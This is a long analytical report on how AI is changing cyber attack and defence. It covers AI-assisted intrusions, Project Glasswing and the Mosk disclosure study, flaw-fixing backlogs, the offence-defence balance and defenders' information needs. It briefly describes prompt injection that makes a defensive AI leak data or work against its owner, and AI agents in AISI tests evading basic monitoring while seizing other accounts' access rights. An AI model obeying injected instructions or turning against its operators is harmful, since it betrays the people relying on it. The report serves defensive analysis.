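Incidents caused by runaway tests are not evidence of how many criminals are using AI. A victim that sees only its own logs could easily mistake a runaway test for a criminal attack, and anyone who counts AI-enabled intrusions has to separate the two. A developer can prevent another runaway test by isolating its tests from the internet, but that doesn't stop an attacker with ARTEX.

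### Volume, speed and sophistication

AI-assisted attacks have very probably become more common since September. The FBI and the British, Swiss and Italian authorities issued warnings within two weeks in November, and several of them had handled cases themselves. But "marked rise" doesn't specify an amount, and part of the rise may come from people recognising these attacks more often. Once agencies publish the names of attack frameworks and the traces they leave, victims know what to look for and whom to tell, which may be why all five Swiss cases arrived within days of each other. Microsoft still saw little AI-orchestrated activity in November. The evidence supports a rise from a low base, but it doesn't yet establish that the total number of successful intrusions has risen sharply.

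The evidence on speed is the strongest of the three because it rests partly on timestamps, which are accurate whether or not investigators have judged the AI's role correctly. Intruders reached subscriber records in about seven minutes and three more servers within 13 minutes, and the Italian cases unfolded over a few hours. Investigators tend to publish their most striking cases, so the typical AI-assisted intrusion is probably slower. But these cases show that a defence can fail completely if it relies on someone reading an alert the next morning.

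The methods used in these intrusions have changed much less than the range of people who can use them. The NCSC saw no new weaknesses or unusual tools, Microsoft recognised most of the techniques used at the internet provider, and the frameworks produce more detectable activity than a careful human would. Exploit writing is an exception. Turning a fix into a working exploit used to take a specialist, but exploit_agent appears to do it unattended. The exploit that Google found in May suggests that criminals can also get AI help with zero-days, but a single case and one unusual month of zero-days are weak evidence of a trend.

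## What has AI done for defenders so far?

AI has helped defenders most with finding software flaws. It has also helped them confirm flaws and write fixes, though people still do much of the checking. There is far less evidence that AI has made defenders faster at installing fixes, detecting intruders or responding to them.

### From a competition to Project Glasswing

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, teams built systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic analysis of the contest, describes it as the largest of its kind to date. For the final, the organisers planted 63 artificial flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams together found 54 of them (86%) and fixed 43 (68%).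 In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and fixed 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws, and spent about $152 per task. DARPA then arranged for all seven systems to become open source and offered $1.4 million in prizes for building them into software that critical infrastructure uses.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. They were to use it to search their own software and open-source programs for flaws, and to fix those flaws before attackers had similar models. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

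Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic withheld most details because the flaws were not yet fixed, so outsiders could not check the totals. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called this secrecy a big problem and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

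### What the November study measured

Researchers can use public vulnerability records to judge the project without relying on Anthropic's totals. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026, and matched them to the companies whose products they affect. The main analysis compares 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join.

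The study estimates this equation, where N is the number of vulnerabilities a firm disclosed in a month:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's larger range of products. The month effect removes changes that affect every firm alike. With both removed, β measures the extra growth in disclosures at firms that had access to Mythos.

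This method assumes that, without Glasswing, the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate. Nobody can test that directly, but two checks support it. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got access, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

| Outcome | Change at firms with access | Compared with |
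|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Chinese firms |
| High-impact vulnerabilities disclosed | About 2.5 times as many | Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within a month of disclosure | Down about two thirds, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
| Number exploited within three months | No detectable change | 26 large firms outside China |

The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784), or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, doesn't change the result, but this is a weak check because the nine Russian firms contributed only 10 vulnerabilities.

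The best evidence that Mythos caused the increase is that firms with access found far more flaws themselves, while reports from outsiders, who didn't have Mythos, rose less. The average firm with access published about 4 vulnerabilities a month that its own staff had found before the launch, and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders only tripled. The typical delay between registering a vulnerability and publishing it also fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the extra disclosures weren't a backlog of old reports.

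Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software companies, changed where they looked for flaws. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the fall may continue an earlier trend. But if the shift is real, companies without Mythos also benefited from the project, because skilled researchers had more time for their products.

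### Why the share fell but the number did not

Attackers exploited about as many of the partners' vulnerabilities after the launch as before, but a smaller share, because the partners disclosed many more. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose 1,140 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls by two thirds, to 0.6%, but people are no safer from those 6.5.

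This effect alone would cut the share by two thirds only if disclosures tripled, and the study's headline figure is only a little more than a doubling. However, that figure gives every firm equal weight, and the largest firms increased their disclosures most. The simple average rose fourfold, from 29 disclosures per firm per month to 116. The estimate of the fall in the share is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, so the true fall could be very small.

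The results therefore don't yet show that Glasswing prevented attacks. If Mythos had helped companies fix flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-day attacks on their products should have fallen, and it didn't. Mosk thinks it is too early to expect a fall, because attackers probably had most of the zero-days they used in those months ready before the launch. Only about four zero-days a month affect the partners' products, so even a large reduction would be hard to detect within half a year.

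The results are more reassuring about the risk that a surge in disclosures would lead to many more attacks, since each disclosure tells attackers where a flaw is. Mosk found no sign of this, although the amount of public exploit code for the partners' vulnerabilities rose by about two thirds. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

### What could bias the comparison

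The most serious problem is that Anthropic chose the partners. They are among the world's largest software companies and may have adopted other AI tools at the same time. The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the increase attributable to Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%.

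A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives an even smaller increase, about 40%, with weaker statistical support. It covers only the first two months after the launch, because some of these firms may have joined in June and Anthropic did not name the organisations that did. Oracle, one of the 26, disclosed about 28 vulnerabilities per month before the launch and 719 per month from June to September. These numbers support the study's conclusion if Oracle had Mythos by then, but suggest that Mythos was not essential if Oracle used other tools.

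Chinese law could also distort the results. Companies there must report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days, and the state could have started withholding more of them after April. That would make the partners' growth look larger than it was. But published vulnerabilities in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by independent bodies hardly changed. These checks can't detect vulnerabilities that never reached a public database.

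The results on exploitation are weaker than those on disclosure. Investigators usually notice attacks on the partners' products by the day a vulnerability becomes public, but for Chinese products the typical delay is 175 days. In the period the study used for its three-month comparison, attackers exploited only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products within three months, against 59 in the partners' products. Mosk therefore calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

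Disclosures are also an imperfect measure of discoveries, and this could bias the result either way. A company that used to fix its own flaws quietly may have started to publish them, which would exaggerate the effect of Mythos. But most of the flaws the partners found were still secret, so the study may also understate the effect. The partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

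### Searching cloud and government systems

Organisations that don't sell software can use AI to search for mistakes in how they have set up their systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for such mistakes in a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. Staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

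AISI tried three methods. A model read the source code, an AI agent tried to break through internal barriers on its own, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. The second and third methods found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this route for less than £150, and model use for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Those figures exclude the engineers' time, and few organisations have staff with AISI's experience of running AI agents.

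British government departments have tried something similar on a larger scale. In a first trial, nine departments searched their public code, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026). A later trial, Project Dromos, found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws in government systems* (2026).

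That total is a poor measure of the danger, because a trivial setting and a flaw that exposes citizens' records each count once. The rise from 400 to 1,300 also doesn't show that government systems got worse or that the models got better. *When AI leaves the lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) account of the first trial, announced a second phase with more departments, more models and closed-source code. A wider search would find more flaws even if nothing else had changed.

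### Confirming and ranking what the AI finds

When a flaw is reported, someone has to confirm that it is real and decide how urgent it is. AI has become much more reliable at the first task. Anthropic has been scanning open-source software, and it pays six outside security firms to check the results. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). This figure makes the models look slightly better than they are, because it includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

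Mythos is better at finding real flaws than at judging how severe they are. By May, the reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. A team that trusted the model's ratings would have treated more than a third of those findings as more urgent than they were.

AISI had the same problem when its models read source code. This method took the least effort to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented. Only experienced engineers could tell these from real vulnerabilities, so the method ended up taking the most human time.

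One way to reduce this work is to make the AI prove its claims. Microsoft's MDASH uses teams of agents to find flaws and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company began offering MDASH to selected US government agencies in September. Such tests work best for flaws that make a program crash, because the crash is the proof. They work less well when a program runs normally but shows users something they shouldn't see, because the tester has to know what the designers intended.

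Even with reliable models, checking has not kept up with discovery. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed about 17% of them. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the whole process.

### Writing fixes

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. They did worse on the real flaws than on the planted ones. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 fixes for the 12 real flaws in Java programs, but none for the six in programs written in C, which is used for much basic system software.

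A fix that passes a competition's tests may still be unsuitable for release. The program's maintainers have to check that the fix removes the cause of the flaw, doesn't break anything users rely on, and doesn't introduce new flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites expert warnings that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time.

Companies that own their code seem to be keeping up with repairs. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mosk found that software firms with Mythos fixed flaws reported by an outside programme as quickly as before, with estimates that rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the measure covers only flaws that firms have fixed and disclosed, so it would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

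Open-source software is in a worse position because volunteers maintain much of it. A message on an Openwall mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard from May, which allows a comparison with November.

| Flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
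| Without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, the number of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month and the number of fixes by about 100. The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled. Maintainers had not responded to about 1,450 of the 5,087 reports.

In June, Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix. Anthropic had given two reasons in May. The first was that most reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. The second was that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, almost 1,000 of those reports would still have had no known fix in November. Some may have been duplicates, and others may describe bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

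The main reason is probably that maintainers are overloaded. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and a false report can take as long to investigate as a real one.

Anthropic has added to maintainers' workload in two ways. First, it sent them 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings. If 6% of these were false, the same rate as among the findings that outside firms reviewed, maintainers would have had to investigate and reject about 190 reports. Second, many of the flaws Anthropic reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The company now supports a project that helps maintainers sort incoming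 reports, and it pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing.

The dashboard covers only one company's reports to 680 projects. Maintainers also receive reports from other AI developers, security firms and individuals, so their total workload is larger than the dashboard shows.

### Installing fixes

A fix protects only the systems that install it. Mosk found that the organisations that package Linux for users kept up with the increase, typically passing on a fix within a day. The study has no data on how long users took to install these updates, which is often the slowest step. In the GeoServer case, attackers broke into a second server at the federal agency even though a fix was available.

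More fixes also mean more work for the people who install them. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. A hospital or a bank has to test an update before installing it, because a faulty one can stop important systems. Anthropic advises organisations to shorten this testing. It also recommends measures that help even if a fix arrives late, such as a second login step and complete logs.

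AI helps least with old equipment. Water and electricity companies often run industrial control systems that need custom fixes, and CSIS expects upgrades to be expensive. Small operators often lack the money and expertise to upgrade. Such a company can use AI to find a flaw in its pump controller, but if the manufacturer no longer supports the controller, the company has to replace it or isolate it from the network. Small businesses have the easier option of moving their data to a large cloud provider, which can handle much of the security.

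### Detecting intruders and responding

CSIS concludes that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results still come from controlled tests and pilot projects. AI tools can sort alerts, recognise malware and pick out unusual activity. It is much less clear how many intrusions they stop, and how many false alarms they raise, in ordinary company networks than how many software flaws AI can find.

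One reason is that detection is harder to check. A model can often demonstrate that a flaw is real, but unusual activity could come from an intruder or an employee working late. Intrusions are also rare. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 login sessions a day, 10 of which belong to intruders, and flags 99% of the intruders' sessions and 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 10 correct ones each day. AI can investigate these alarms faster than people can, but it has to be extremely accurate before a company can let it act on them on its own.

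AISI's cloud exercise also tested whether existing tools would detect an AI intruder. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agents did. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take over other accounts' access rights. This suggests organisations can catch AI agents with good monitoring, but AISI doesn't report how much of the activity the more advanced system missed or how quickly anyone could have responded.

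AI has had individual successes on live systems. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a useful result, but Anthropic chose to publish it and didn't say how many frauds the model missed.

The main argument for automated response is speed. An intruder like the one at the internet provider can reach customer records within minutes, and an AI system could disconnect a machine or block an account within seconds. But a wrong decision might cut off a hospital's records or shut down a factory, so an organization has to decide in advance which actions the system may take without human approval. Mistakenly blocking one employee's account for ten minutes does much less harm than mistakenly disconnecting a database.

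Attackers can also target the defensive AI. CSIS describes attacks that insert instructions into the material a defensive system reads, to make it reveal confidential information or work against its owner. A system that can disconnect machines on its own would be a particularly attractive target.

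## Does AI favour attackers or defenders overall?

AI currently seems to favour attackers against organisations that are slow to install fixes. It may come to favour defenders where software makers search their code thoroughly for flaws. No single answer applies everywhere, because attackers and defenders compete in several ways and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

### What the balance measures

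The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive attacks. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it mainly by the resources each side needs to succeed. The idea comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found no consensus in the literature on whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe they do.

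Lohn doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance between attack and defence, because people use the term for cost, damage, the likelihood of conflict and the influence gained by threatening an attack, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose AI makes attacks on hospitals ten times cheaper, but also lets hospitals restore their systems in a day instead of a month. Attackers would gain on cost, but defenders might gain on damage. Lohn therefore asks how AI changes each part of the contest, regardless of who was ahead before.

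The answer also depends on what the attacker is trying to get into.

| Target | How AI helps the defender | How AI helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| New software | The maker can find and fix flaws before release | Developers produce more code, which gives attackers more to search |
| Old software that still gets updates | AI can check and repair code that nobody had time to read | Each fix points to a flaw in systems that have not installed it |
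| Equipment that no longer gets updates | AI can locate it, so that the owner can isolate it | Any flaw that AI finds stays open |
| Large organisations | They can afford the best models and people to check the results | They have more systems to search and more approvals to slow them down |
| Small organisations | They get expertise they could not hire | Attacks on them become cheap enough to pay off |

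Lohn expects small organisations to benefit most from widely available AI expertise. They could configure their systems as well as the best-defended companies, and might even become harder targets than those companies because they have fewer systems to protect. But someone still has to set up the AI, let it make changes and deal with whatever breaks.

### How AI changes the main asymmetries

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each. The assessments are preliminary, and for several arguments AI could have either effect.

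Defenders have an advantage because they choose which machines to connect, which software to run and which risks to refuse, for example by keeping paper ballots. Many organisations use this control badly because using it well takes so much work. One standard American guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and AI could carry out much of what it prescribes. But AI can also weaken defenders' advantage if it replaces the manual controls that people would need after an attack, such as the steering wheel in a hijacked self-driving car.

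Defenders can also observe their own networks, while intruders have to stay quiet. Security teams discard a lot of data because they can't read it all, and AI can read much more of it. Defenders can run a large model where that data is stored. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machine or send data to a model elsewhere, and either could raise an alarm. This advantage disappears when the attacker works outside the network, for example by searching open-source code for flaws. It also helps little if nobody reviews the alerts, as when the federal agency in the GeoServer case missed its first one.

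An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, but each attempt usually has to get past several defences. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent defences. One attempt then succeeds about 3% of the time, but after 22 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 50%. Each extra defence of the same quality halves the chance per attempt, so the defender would need three or four more to offset a tenfold increase in attempts. That is achievable, but only if the defences are independent, and one trick might defeat them all if the same AI model runs them.

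Finally, attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders can. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again, although the attempt may give away the method. A defender's mistake can shut down the business, as in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights. Unreliable AI is therefore more useful to attackers than to defenders, but this advantage should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them faster, because installing updates has usually taken longer than writing them.

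### The race to find flaws and the race to install fixes

A simple calculation shows why the slow step matters so much. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that attackers search for a given flaw at a rate that would find it once a year on average, that defenders search three times as fast, and that discoveries come at random. The chance that attackers find the flaw first is

a / (a + d)

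where a is the attackers' rate and d the defenders' rate.

| Who gets faster | Attackers' rate per year | Defenders' rate per year | Chance that attackers are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Both, tenfold | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Attackers only, tenfold | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Defenders only, tenfold | 1 | 30 | 3% |

If both sides search ten times faster, attackers are just as likely to find a given flaw first, but someone finds the average flaw after nine days instead of three months. If a program has 100 such flaws, attackers would still find about 25 of them first, and defenders would have to deal with those zero-days in a tenth of the time.

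The race after a fix comes out is less even. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers take 20 days to work backwards from the fix to an exploit. The organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 1 day and installation still takes 30, the exposure grows to 29 days:

exposure = installation time − time to build the exploit

Writing the fix faster wouldn't shorten this period, because it starts when the fix is released. To get back to 10 days of exposure, the organisation would have to install the fix within 11 days. Attackers have almost nothing left to gain from more speed, since even an instant exploit would add only one day. From then on, the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders install fixes.

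The attackers' part of this example is already realistic for some software, since exploit_agent appears to turn fixes for web applications into exploits without human help. Withers warned of this in 2025 and added that the obvious response, installing every fix automatically and immediately, brings back the risk of a faulty update.

Longer exposure can also attract more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a population of attackers that can grow for as long as a flaw stays unpatched. If one group starts attacking and the number doubles every week, there would be about 3 groups after 10 days and about 18 after 29. The extra 19 days would therefore do more harm per day than the first 10.

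Other models treat open vulnerabilities as a queue that grows as flaws are discovered and shrinks as they are fixed. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the queue grows substantially when AI quadruples the rate of new vulnerabilities and attacks but adds nothing to defenders' capacity. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also assumes that overloaded teams get worse at deciding which flaws matter, and concludes that faster discovery isn't enough on its own. These results come from models and depend on the rates chosen for them. But it takes little modelling to see that finding more flaws won't make a company safer if it receives 300 fixes a month and can install only 150.

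### The case for attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects this imbalance to last. His explanation, in the September 2026 NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

Martin reports Chismon's argument that automated tools do well when success is clear, as it is for attackers, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Defenders often get no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may have an undetected intruder. They also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down however good their AI is.

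*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists everyday problems for defenders, with examples from the NCSC: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when systems can go down for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it will break. A better model doesn't solve any of these problems, although it could make the last one easier by predicting what the change will break.

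The argument is stronger for organisations that run software than for companies that make it. A software maker can work on a copy of its code, and if a crash no longer happens after a fix, the fix has clearly worked. This fits the evidence so far that AI has helped defenders most with finding flaws. Some attackers also have internal politics. The operators of GTG-1002 stopped to approve each exploitation, and intelligence services must satisfy lawyers and superiors.

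Speed alone is also a poor argument that AI gives attackers a new advantage. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers in 2017, without modern AI. AI does add the ability to adapt when the first method fails.

Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judge riskier ones by features such as how far an action reaches and whether it can be undone. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, an AI defence system for government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and advises organisations not to wait for it.

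Withers also argues that cost can favour attackers, because the best results increasingly come from running a model for longer, which costs more. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could search 20 for $20,000 and stop at the first way in. This matters less for widely used software, because its maker can search once on behalf of every customer. The price of a given level of AI capability has also fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Withers, so the cost problem mainly concerns the newest models.

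AI could make sophisticated cyberattacks more useful to states in war, even if they succeeded no more often, by cutting preparation from months to days. The long preparation has made these attacks hard to time with a military operation, and Withers thinks this helps explain why Russian cyberattacks played a modest role in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 Withers still called a fully autonomous hacker speculative, but GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network has brought it much closer.

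### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles directly in 23 matches between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each team received an identical vulnerable Linux machine. One agent on each team defended its machine with full administrative access, while another attacked the opponent's machine, knowing only its address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

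| What a team achieved | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept all services available and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders look far ahead if fixing one flaw counts as success (a statistically significant difference, p = 0.02), but the lead disappears once they also have to keep their services running. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services running, often because the defending agent had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. This is the best experimental support for Chismon's point about live systems, although a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

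Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers don't have an inevitable advantage. But "near parity" is a generous description of the result, because 23 matches can't rule out a large difference. Under the strictest definition of defence, the data are compatible with anything from a defensive lead of 4 percentage points to an offensive lead of 30. A failed attack also didn't automatically count as a successful defence. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 teams met the strictest definition, because a team that was never broken into didn't qualify unless it had also fixed something.

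The setting was unlike most real attacks. The defender knew an attack was coming and could change the machine without anyone's permission, while the attacker had only 15 minutes, which left little time for a long intrusion. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The study is good evidence that which side appears to win can depend on how success is defined. It is weak evidence about who would win today, because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and is far weaker than current models. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are also affiliated with the company that develops the tool they tested.

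### Whether defenders win once the flaws run out

The most hopeful argument for defenders is that a program contains a limited number of flaws. Once users install a fix for a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against them again. Lohn thinks AI may let defenders find and fix most flaws, which would leave even superhuman attackers with little to exploit. Defenders could also write more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. No attacker, however intelligent, can break such a program directly, but attackers can still target what the proof assumes, such as reliable hardware.

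Withers, by contrast, calls the number of vulnerabilities in complex software "effectively inexhaustible", at least while people develop software as they do now. If so, more powerful tools would keep finding more. Early evidence is mixed. Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, but it found hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends largely on whether strong models find every flaw that weaker ones do. Suppose a program has 100,000 flaws, defenders with a strong model fix 99,000 of them, and attackers with a weaker model find 1,000. If the strong model finds everything the weaker one does, the defenders will have fixed all 1,000. If both models find flaws at random, about 10 of the 1,000 will still be open, and one may be enough for an attack. Withers wants researchers to measure this overlap, because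 it also determines how risky it is to let attackers have slightly older models.

Even if software flaws ran out, attackers could still get in through stolen passwords, phishing and badly configured systems. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November relied largely on such weaknesses, and organisations create new ones every day.

The advantage may switch sides more than once. Lohn describes a possible path in which moderately capable AI first helps defenders, expert-level AI then favours attackers, and superhuman AI finally helps defenders build systems that nobody can break into. *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026) reports a more optimistic view from Galina Antova, who runs the defence start-up Kai. She thinks attackers are ahead now but defenders could gain a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months. But her company sells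 autonomous defence, and 18 months is a short time to replace equipment that hospitals and water companies keep for decades.

### What policy can change

Withers argues that the outcome is "not predetermined", because governments and AI companies can influence which side benefits first. They can give defenders early access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, whose partners then disclosed vulnerabilities much faster. But a six-month head start protects only systems whose owners install the fixes within those six months.

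CNAS also proposes ways to reduce the number of flaws or the cost of removing them. Governments could fund AI tools that translate old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, or that make mathematical proofs of security practical for ordinary software. They could also pay for work on open-source programs, which many companies rely on but few support. These measures would help with new and actively maintained software, but would do little for devices that no one maintains, such as a pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

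Withers also wants governments to buy more secure products and hold companies accountable for security failures. These measures address a problem that better AI may not solve. In 2007 MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of vulnerability that were already well documented and easy to detect. Most are still among the most common and dangerous. Software makers have known how to avoid these flaws for almost twenty years, so many of them probably lacked a strong enough reason to do it.

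## What information do defenders lack, and what would they do with it?

Defenders already know about most of the weaknesses that AI-enabled attackers exploit, but they know much less about how soon new AI capabilities will reach attackers or how much attackers already use AI. Better information would help organisations that can act on it, such as software makers and national agencies. Many smaller organisations lack the money and staff to act even on what they know now.

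### Which information serves which decision

Information is useful to a defender if it could change what the defender does. Suppose a break-in through a small hospital's old records server would cost £500,000, and the hospital could prevent one for a year by spending £20,000 to isolate the server. Isolating it is worth the money if the chance of a break-in that year is above 4% (£20,000 ÷ £500,000).

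A hospital that estimates the chance at 2% will leave the server as it is. If it learned that AI had raised the chance to 10%, it would isolate the server and be £30,000 better off on average. Learning that the chance had risen only to 3% wouldn't change its decision. The information also wouldn't help if the hospital couldn't afford the £20,000 to isolate the server.

| Information | Decision it informs | Who can use it |
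|---|---|---|
| Capability results (what AI systems achieve in tests) | How fast to patch and which old systems to retire | National agencies and large companies |
| Advance notice of a model's release | When to have staff ready and finish urgent repairs | Software makers, agencies and companies with security teams |
| Attackers' techniques | What to detect | Organisations with analysts, and firms that monitor networks for others |
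| Indicators of compromise | What to search for now | Almost anyone, because security products can load them automatically |
| Specific flaws | What to fix | The software's maker, then everyone who runs the software |
| Safeguard performance (how well AI companies block misuse) | How much misuse to expect | National agencies and AI companies |

A hospital with two IT staff can use indicators and fixes without knowing anything about AI, because its antivirus software and its suppliers' updates deliver them. It can use information about techniques only if it pays another firm to monitor its network. It can't use a score on a cyber range until someone turns the score into an instruction, such as a deadline for installing fixes. The NCSC can use all six kinds of information, but mainly to advise others, because it doesn't run their systems.

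Even large companies may struggle to interpret AI developers' danger ratings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level called "Critical". A model can reach Microsoft's by giving a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with major vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's requires a model that can attack hardened systems largely by itself. The Forum also found little agreement on what counts as good security practice at the organisation being attacked. A bank deciding how fast to patch will therefore learn more from a description of how the model was tested than from its rating.

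Public test results can also come too late to give defenders advance notice. AISI published its result for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model, according to Constantin. The NCSC responded on the day of publication, so it evidently knew the result earlier. Two weeks make little difference to a hospital that needs months to replace a server, but a software company could have used the time to put more people on repairs.

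A general warning can give more notice than a test result. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations in May to get ready for a wave of fixes, about four months before Microsoft's record release. Companies could act on that warning without knowing when any particular model would launch.

Defenders can better estimate how many attackers to expect if they know how well a model's safeguards work. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. If its safeguards stop 99% of them, 10 get through, but if the same model's safeguards stop only 90%, 100 do, even though its capabilities haven't changed. AISI tests safeguards as well as capabilities, and did so for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

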